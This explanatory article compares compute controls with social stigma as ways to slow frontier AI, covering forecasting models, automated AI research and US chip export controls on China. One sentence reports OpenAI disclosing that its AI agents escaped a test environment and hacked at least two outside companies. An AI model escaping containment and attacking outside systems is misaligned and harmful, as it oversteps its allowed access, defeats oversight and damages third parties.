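# Slowing frontier AI: controlling computing power compared with making the work disreputable

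## What slowing AI means and what each lever acts on

Proposals to slow AI aim to delay the arrival of very powerful systems. Most of them concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. Most also rely on one of two levers. The first is control over compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A government uses this lever when it forbids the sale of certain chips. The second is stigma, meaning social disapproval of people for the work they do, which makes them lose standing, jobs or friends. For example, a graduate might turn down a job at an AI company because friends would think less of anyone who took it.

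People who want a slowdown mostly fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to make it safe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety work takes time and will fail if developers have too little time between one generation of AI and the next. Some opponents think the danger is far-fetched. Others take it seriously but expect a slowdown to hand the lead to less careful developers or authoritarian states, or to concentrate control over AI in a few hands. They also worry about a compute overhang, which is unused computing power that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when the limits end. A slowdown would also delay whatever cures and growth AI would bring. Carlsmith favours having the means to slow down, but his main worries about using them include the concentration of power and the loss of ground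 to authoritarian states.

### Slowing progress and restricting use

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, counted three things as slowing AI: lowering the speed of progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied in peterhartree's forum thread *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that this grouped too many things together. Brundage would define slowing as a reduction in the rate at which peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. On that definition, a company that builds a stronger model but keeps it from the public has restricted the model's use without slowing AI.

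Another participant in the thread, Seo Sanghyeon, objected that the two are connected, because a company that holds back its products earns less and so has less to spend on the next model. Brundage answered that the connection was loose, because chips had become cheaper mainly through general progress in semiconductors and demand from video games, and much research money did not depend on selling the most powerful systems. He allowed that this might change as data centres took a larger share of chip sales and more companies sold powerful language models. Both have since happened, so restricting use now probably slows progress more than it would have in 2022. The distinction still matters, because a rule can restrict use without slowing research.

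Defining slowing as a rate also lets us calculate how much a slowdown delays later milestones. Suppose progress runs at half its normal speed for two years and then recovers. Developers have done one year's work in two, so every later milestone arrives a year late. In general, a slowdown to a fraction *f* of normal speed for *T* years delays later milestones by (1 − *f*) × *T* years, provided that progress then returns to its normal speed. An overhang makes progress faster than normal after the slowdown, which shortens the delay. Pacing, now a common word for deliberate slowing, means delay in this sense and does not necessarily involve stopping.

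### The inputs to AI progress

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI. Data is what a system learns from. Algorithms are the methods of learning, including the model's design and training procedure. Compute carries out the arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP, or single operations; a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion of them. Developers also need researchers and engineers to combine these inputs, and money to pay for all of it.

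These inputs can partly substitute for one another. Better methods get the same capability from less compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as other researchers already had. With more hardware, a developer can also get by with cruder methods. A shortage of one input therefore tends to shift effort to the others. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute slows the search for better methods as well as the large training runs.

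Both levers reach all five inputs, though by different routes.

| Input | How a limit on compute reaches it | How disapproval reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Developers can buy fewer chips, or may connect fewer of them | Suppliers refuse to sell, and towns refuse to host data centres |
| Researchers | The same staff can run fewer experiments | Fewer people enter the field, and some leave |
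| Algorithms | New methods take longer to test | Researchers publish less and share less know-how |
| Data | Developers can process and generate less of it | Owners of text and images withhold them |
| Money | Investors see less return where money cannot buy chips | Investors and donors stay away |

The right-hand column is more speculative. It is based on the claim in Geoffrey Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* that talent, funding, hardware and training data are all vulnerable to public outrage.

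### Four properties of compute

Governments find it hard to control data, algorithms or finished models, because anyone who has a copy can make another. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them governable.

Computing power is detectable, because building a frontier system often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver chips and a cloud company, which rents out computing power, can close an account. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and estimate how many operations they can perform, so a rule can set a numerical threshold that a third party can check. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A handful of firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet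 lithography that prints the finest patterns on them, so a rule that binds those firms also constrains nearly all their customers.

Each property supports a different kind of rule. A reporting requirement depends on detection and counting, while an export ban depends on exclusion and concentration. A research compute cap limits the share of its chips a company may use to make AI more capable. It depends almost entirely on counting, but it also requires someone to judge which work the cap covers.

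Sastry and colleagues list twelve possible uses of compute policy, from a registry of chips to a joint international project. Changing the overall pace of AI progress is only one of them, and they do not argue for it; they disagree among themselves about which of the twelve are desirable. They also acknowledge that focusing on deep learning, the compute-intensive method behind current AI, biases their analysis towards concluding that compute matters. The weaknesses they identify in compute controls are serious for anyone who wants to slow AI. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Some dangerous narrow systems need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

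### The routes of reputation

Disapproval works through many separate decisions, with no central point of control like the chip factory. The earliest decision is whether to enter the field, since students choose a specialism partly by what their teachers and friends respect. People already doing capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI more able, may leave it or move to safety research. Those who stay may publish less, or find that colleagues elsewhere no longer share the practical know-how that never gets into papers. Funders decide which work they want to be associated with. Legislators, regulators and planning boards decide what to permit, and they notice what voters dislike. Disapproval can therefore lead to controls on computing power, if there is enough public hostility to produce a law that limits chips.

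Grace's essay contains the most careful early account of how such pressure can coordinate people who have signed no agreement. If building a certain AI were plainly bad for the builder, accurate information might be enough to prevent it, just as almost nobody eats sand because almost everybody knows that it does them no good. People also avoid what is "not done", which is why hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even among those who find it handsome. Some norms about speech persist although only a minority believes in them, because people who fail to enforce them are punished too. Information has to convince nearly everyone, whereas a small committed group can sustain a norm that punishes bystanders, even a mistaken one.

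Grace also argued that obstruction takes little understanding. People who could not explain genetic engineering have still held it back by disliking it, and clumsy regulation unintentionally slows things down every day. That seems right if the goal is to slow a whole field. It is less reassuring if the delay is meant to give safety research time to catch up, because a public that dislikes "AI" may not distinguish safety researchers from other AI researchers, and much safety research needs frontier models and chips. Compute limits have the same problem, though a written rule can exempt a category of work.

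### From restricting computers to pacing

The comparison between the levers began in online discussions in the early 2010s, when people debated whether to restrict AI research or the computers it ran on. Sceptics thought a ban on research was hopeless. They argued that inspectors can track the rare material and heavy equipment needed for nuclear weapons, but AI research needed only a few computers, and no monitor could tell dangerous code from harmless code. One answer was to restrict the hardware, since AI would need cleverer programs to run on weaker computers. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors and even destroying existing ones, though he later decided that no such restriction could work.

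Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* made the strongest early argument for slowing AI through hardware. Moore's law is the trend towards cheaper and denser chips, which Branwen pointed out depended on very few factories. About 20 manufacturers could make chips at an older standard of miniaturisation, but only five could at the newest standard of the time. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning a single plant at more than $26 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Branwen was concerned with brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which would need enormous computing power. Slower hardware would make emulation less likely to arrive before AI built from scratch. Branwen examines whether governments could slow hardware but does not argue that they should, reasoning that slower economic growth also kills people.

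That argument has held up well, while the sceptics' premise has weakened because frontier AI now takes far more than a few computers. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium, which earlier writers had used to argue that controls would fail.

Support for making frontier AI work disreputable came from people worried about AI risk. Advocates said that a small research field could change its norms faster than a legislature could pass a law. They also said that norms were harder to evade than legal limits, since engineers would respond to a cap on a model's parameter count by storing each parameter with more precision. Critics replied that companies build large models because customers want them, and that disapproving of researchers does not reduce that demand.

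Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), compared the AI world to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. Alexander gave reasons to dislike a campaign for slower progress. It would sour friendships between AI developers and safety advocates, and it would discourage the most careful companies first, leaving the field to the reckless.

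Grace's essay, four months later, was largely an answer to these objections. It listed reducing compute, criticizing the work publicly, publishing less and redirecting funding as ways to slow AI, without ranking them. To show that restraint is ordinary, Grace listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and a vaccine against strep A. American regulators barred human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine shows that delay is possible, but opponents of slowing AI could also use it as a strong example of the harm delay can do.

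Grace used a toy game to examine the fear of losing a race. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. If nothing else can go wrong, each player does better by building whatever the other does, which is the usual arms race. Grace then added a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, at a loss of 10 to each player. Building alone now yields −1 on average, against 0 if both abstain. If the other player builds, building yields −6 on average and abstaining yields −10. Each player should therefore do what the other does. With these payoffs, that holds for any chance of disaster between 45% and 90%. Below that range the arms race returns, and above it nobody should build. Grace says the numbers are made up. Carlsmith raises a harder problem with games of this kind, which is that real players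 disagree about the danger, and one who thinks it imaginary will build whatever the others do.

Grace tentatively concluded that slowing AI was probably worth trying and certainly worth thinking about. Huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, though regulation or general distaste often delays technologies for much longer. Even one year would give safety researchers and diplomats more time to work, and public opinion more time to change.

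By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using similar language. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Beatrice Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

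The target of the proposals has also shifted. In August, Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* described the main dispute as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. When AI systems do the research, progress depends less on how many people are willing to do it and more on the chips those systems run on.

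## How much delay a loss of chips or of researchers would cause

Comparing the loss of chips with the loss of researchers requires a measure of AI progress and a formula that relates progress to both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of software tasks, then find the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses these two trends to estimate how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

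### From compute to the time horizon

Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, a number for the quality of the algorithms. If a better method gets the same result from half the compute, *A* doubles. The second part covers how quickly *A* rises, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general:

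speed of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is experimental compute, the chips on which researchers try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much the work speeds up as *E* grows, and β sets how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The formula has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of chips limits the research. They call this assumption plausible, and it also keeps the mathematics simple.

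Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of *A* speeds up or slows down until *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. At recent growth rates, any gap from this steady state halves within months.

The time horizon rises with both training compute and algorithms. Let γ be the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more of either. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, then

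growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The time horizon and compute have each grown at a constant rate, so γ must have been constant too. Progress is then proportional to the growth of compute, not to the number of chips a company has, so halving that growth would halve progress. If a company kept all its chips but its compute stopped growing, its progress would eventually fall towards zero in this model.

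A constant γ also means that, for models built with the same algorithms, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Using one slope for all 30 data points gave a fit of 0.906, where 1 is perfect. The largest models fell below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data instead of giving the bigger ones more. Adjusting for this raised the fit to 0.949.

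That is good evidence that training compute and ability are linked, though it comes from only two families, and the researchers do not call it decisive. It does not test the equation for algorithmic progress, and any comparison between chips and people depends on that equation.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the bend in the data may indicate, the delay for even week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two. These delays would result from a company's shortage of money and chips,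 without any policy to slow AI.

### Adding researchers to the formula

An appendix to the paper brings in people. It replaces experimental compute with a blend of compute and research staff, in which staff have a weight α and compute has the rest. If staff numbers grow at a rate *n*, the formula becomes

growth of *Y* = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × *g* + (λ/β) × α × *n*]

The values α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95 come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With these values, the weight on compute is 1 + 0.95 × 0.33 = 1.31, and the weight on researchers is 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.47, so researchers contribute 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30 to the expression in square brackets.

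Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of compute would cut progress by about 45%. They do not give a figure for halving the growth in researchers, but their formula implies about 5%. The formula is linear, so halving both growth rates would cut progress by 50%, and compute accounts for about 45 of those percentage points.

That 5% is sensitive to the inputs. The 45% figure implies that OpenAI's compute grew at least roughly sixfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of four- to fivefold a year for training compute across the field, and two- to threefold for staff at the leading companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of λ/β for language models as 1.89, twice the value in the appendix. With these numbers, the same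 formula gives the following cuts in progress.

| Compute growth per year | Staff growth per year | λ/β | Cut from halving compute growth | Cut from halving staff growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the appendix | 1.6-fold | 0.95 | 45% | 5% |
| 4.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.95 | 43% | 7% |
| 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.95 | 39% | 11% |
| 4.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.89 | 40% | 10% |
| 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.89 | 35% | 15% |

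Compute matters much more than staff in every row, both because it contributes through training as well as experiments and because it has grown much faster, so halving its growth takes away more. If the two grew equally fast, the appendix's weights would make compute only about twice as important as staff.

### Slower recruitment and sudden departures

A campaign against AI work might deter students for many years, which would slow staff growth. Over ten years, a 5% cut in the speed of progress would cause a delay of six months, and a 15% cut a year and a half. Halving the growth of compute over the same period would delay progress by three and a half to four and a half years.

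A scandal might instead make many researchers quit at once. In the formula, the long-run quality of algorithms varies with the number of researchers to the power 0.64, and 0.5^0.64 is 0.64. If half of all researchers left and recruitment then continued at its old rate, algorithms would end up 36% worse at any given date than they would otherwise have been, but they would keep improving as fast as before. With the paper's estimate of 0.454 for γ, the time horizon would be about 18% shorter. Since it doubles every seven months, the field would be about two months behind. A one-off loss of half of all compute would put it about four months behind. Losing nine in ten researchers would cause a delay of about seven months, and losing nine in ten chips would cause a delay of about fourteen.

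These delays also follow from the paper's formula, and the ones for very large losses are hard to believe. The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, but a company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would lose people who know things nobody has written down, and it might not be able to run a large training job at all. The estimates behind the formula come from years of rapid growth, so they are little help in predicting the effects of a collapse. On the other hand, a researcher who quits one AI company in disgust and joins another barely slows the field.

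### Whether chips can replace people

The appendix assumes that a company can make up for 1% fewer researchers with about 2% more experimental compute, however few researchers remain. This sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change, at exactly 1. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

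Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily chips and researchers can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies moved heavily towards compute. From this shift, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

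But the models were growing too. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest one, each useful experiment becomes more expensive even as chips get cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that experiments and researchers are strong complements.

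Neither estimate is reliable. The study has 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and its headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. In one check, pricing compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still described the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute their research teams get and compare the results.

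How much the answer matters depends on how many people leave. The table below uses Whitfill and Wu's formula for research output, with the illustrative assumption that staff and compute matter equally at first.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output lost if half the staff leave | If nine in ten leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 27% | 54% |
| 1 (as in the appendix) | 29% | 68% |
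| 0.83 (mild complements) | 30% | 72% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | 90% |

The first three rows hardly differ for a moderate exodus of researchers. The exodus would be much more damaging only if researchers and chips were near-perfect complements and researchers were the scarcer input. If chips were scarcer, the first researchers to leave would be those waiting for computing time, so their departure would cause no delay. Whitfill and Wu's second model suggests that chips are scarcer, since it holds the number of near-frontier experiments at each company constant while staff numbers rise. In the same model, a company that lost half its compute and halved both its training and its experiments could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because its frontier model would be smaller. A limit on chips would then slow progress by making models smaller, without slowing the search for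 better methods.

### How much compute it takes to find a better method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 inventions used in two openly published language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres. The inventors of the Transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the inventions took almost no computation in total because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

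Barnett favours giving up some speed for safety, but concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This may underestimate the effect of such limits, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in larger models. Barnett also had no access to the leading companies' secret methods and did not cover post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run. However, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that need less testing, which would reduce the effect of the limits.

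The amount of hardware used for a typical invention is also roughly doubling each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A limit at that level might slow the search for new methods, although it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Some new methods help little without a great deal of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from that period from a small model, one at a time and together, to measure their effect. All the changes they tested made the small model less than ten times more efficient.

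Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute used in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Correcting how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data also helped mainly at large scale. In their reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of a total gain of 3,360-fold, on a logarithmic scale.

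The two studies are compatible. Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but most of its value appeared only when developers trained far larger models. Researchers under a tight limit on compute could still invent such a method, but they would gain less from it and might overlook it, since it would look like a modest improvement in a small model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such limits may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

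However, their largest Transformers had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. The study also stops in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of the pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and they might look for different methods if it stopped.

### When AI does the research

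So far "researchers" has meant people. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of human researchers, so a company can get more research labour by running more chips. Whitfill and Wu count total labour as the human staff plus the number of AI researchers that the company's chips can run. Buying chips raises that number, and so do better algorithms, which reduce the compute each AI researcher needs. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that compute increasingly turns into manpower, because it can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

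Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far AI has taken over AI research. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic's staff divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In September 2026, the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

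Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with its researchers' decisions. A model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, but all these indicators have risen.

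A shortage of researchers slows progress less as AI automates their work. The formula with researchers gives staff a weight of 0.64, which shifts to compute as AI takes over. If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers grew in step with compute, halving the growth of compute would again halve progress, and a boycott by human researchers would have no direct effect. Disapproval could then slow progress only through its effects on chips, money or the law.

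In the meantime, the people who do what AI cannot may have more influence than before. Tadepalli treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done, so the tasks only people can do limit overall progress. If people are needed for a share *h* of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to no more than *h*^(−2.6) times what the human staff would produce alone. If Anthropic's 26% meant that AI could fully take over that share of tasks, which is a generous assumption given the supervision, *h* would be 0.74 and the ceiling would be about 2.2 times. The ceiling is proportional to the number of people, so a company close to it would lose half its output if it lost half its researchers. By the time AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be more than 360 times the output of the human staff, and few companies would be anywhere near it.

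Automation makes limits on compute more effective, because they then restrict research labour as well as experiments. But better AI might also improve algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms again. Progress could then accelerate without new chips, which many writers call a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules this out by assumption. Stopping the growth of compute would not prevent such an explosion. A government would have to reduce the compute used for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a strict cap of this kind would delay the explosion by about a year.

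It is uncertain whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made research at least 15% more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the version called Opus 4.8. Even if its users did become four times as productive over that time, the gain per point is only about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). That is below the 15% threshold, though the effect per point seems to be growing.

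Tadepalli ran simulations over the range of published estimates, with chips and human staff held fixed, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of them, but warns against reading this figure as a probability. The outcome depended most often on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance, so Tadepalli suggests that a government that wants to slow AI should target those efficiency gains. The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which might be enough to stop the acceleration. According to Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, if compute and labour were even mild complements, with an elasticity of 0.83, the supply of chips would limit the speed-up in software progress from an unlimited number of superhuman AI researchers to a factor of about 30, which is still very large.

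### Compute overhang

Opponents of limits on compute argue that an overhang could erase the delay, and Whitfill and colleagues' model supports this. If a government holds research compute below its trend for two years and then lets it return to that trend, training compute recovers at once. Algorithms lag for a while because of the missed experiments, but their long-run quality depends on current experimental compute, so they eventually catch up too and no delay remains. In the model, the delay lasts only if compute stays below its old path after the limit ends.

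The catch-up could also be dangerous. Training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, so a two-year freeze would leave room for a 20-fold jump. Carlsmith warns that such a jump could harm a society that had not had time to adapt, and lists this among the risks of slowing AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. He views pacing more favorably, with governments speeding up or slowing down development depending on how well institutions are coping.

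The size of the overhang depends on what the limit restricts. If governments restrict the manufacture of chips, few will accumulate, and new factories take years to build. If they restrict only what companies may do with their chips, the chips stay in data centres serving customers, and a company could quickly move them back to research. A government could prevent a single jump by lifting such a cap in stages, if it kept control for long enough.

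Carlsmith points out that algorithmic improvements can also accumulate, so any compute that escapes the limits becomes more powerful every year. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this matters less for small hidden projects than for large ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, they estimate that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over three years, that is a gain of about 16-fold at the frontier and just over threefold for a small cluster.

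Gloor (2023) argues in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* that the strength of the overhang objection depends on when transformative AI arrives. During the current "ramp-up" phase, developers can still raise their spending quickly. Once they reach the most they are willing to pay, training runs will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. If transformative AI needs more compute than the ramp-up can supply, using up the spare spending now makes its arrival more gradual, which supports the objection. If it arrives during the ramp-up, spending could still increase suddenly, and faster progress now mainly brings the danger closer. OpenAI's projections show compute growth slowing from about 2028, so the objection is weak for anyone who expects transformative AI before then and stronger for anyone who expects it much later.

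Gloor also argued against saving any slowdown for a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when safety researchers could study models very like the dangerous ones. People might not recognise that period when it came, and could not make it last if they did, because algorithms would keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute. Gloor concluded that only starting earlier would gain more time, and thought that slowing too early might do little harm, while slowing too late could not be undone. That comparison omits what people would lose by waiting for the benefits of AI, the loss that matters most to many opponents of slowing down.

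## United States chip export controls on China since 2022

The largest attempt to deny computing power to AI developers began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules were meant to hold back a rival, and they put no limit on what American companies could build. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The rules are still useful evidence for anyone who wants to slow AI in general, because they show how well a government can keep chips from well-funded, talented developers and how far those developers then fall behind.

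### How the rules work

The Commerce Department requires sellers to get a licence for chips above a performance threshold. It scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the data links on its chips and kept selling them in China as the A800 and H800.

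A year later the department dropped the test of link speed and added a test of density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. A dense chip now needs a licence if it scores 1,600 or more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H100 and the H200, a version with more and faster memory, score almost ten times that limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for less dense chips. It did arithmetic slowly but had fast memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model.

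Limits on chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make the same ones. The 2022 rules therefore also restricted the sale of American chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese factories and barred Americans from helping to run them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to other essential toolmakers, added their own restrictions in 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Much equipment stayed on sale, however, and China spent $38 billion in 2024 with large toolmakers from these three countries.

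TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. But the United States claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so TSMC needs an American licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer.

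### Tightening and reversal

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts AI chips, chipmaking tools and American expertise |
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | The department restricts high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces caps on chip exports to most countries, to start in May |
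| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales to China |
| May 2025 | It drops the Biden caps before they start |
| July–August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | It opens the way to H200 sales, case by case, and takes 25% |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

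Trade explains at least one of the reversals. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. The decision on the H200 went much further than the one on the H20, since the H200's performance score is nearly seven times as high. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

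As of December 2026, companies can still apply to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but its flagship chips remain off limits. The November rule is the tightest of President Trump's second term. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that the rule stops Chinese developers from freely renting American chips abroad, makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, and adds licence requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* (2026) lists Singapore and Malaysia among the countries affected. Reports differ on when the rule applies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says companies have 90 days. Either way, the rule is too recent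 to have affected the figures below.

### Chinese compute

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the site's compute for the research group Epoch AI. They calculated the computers' maximum power draw from the number and size of the cooling units, then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the three buildings in operation held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

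Horinger has about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be far below Colossus 2's current compute. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

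The two countries differ less in computing capacity than these two sites do. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at nine times.

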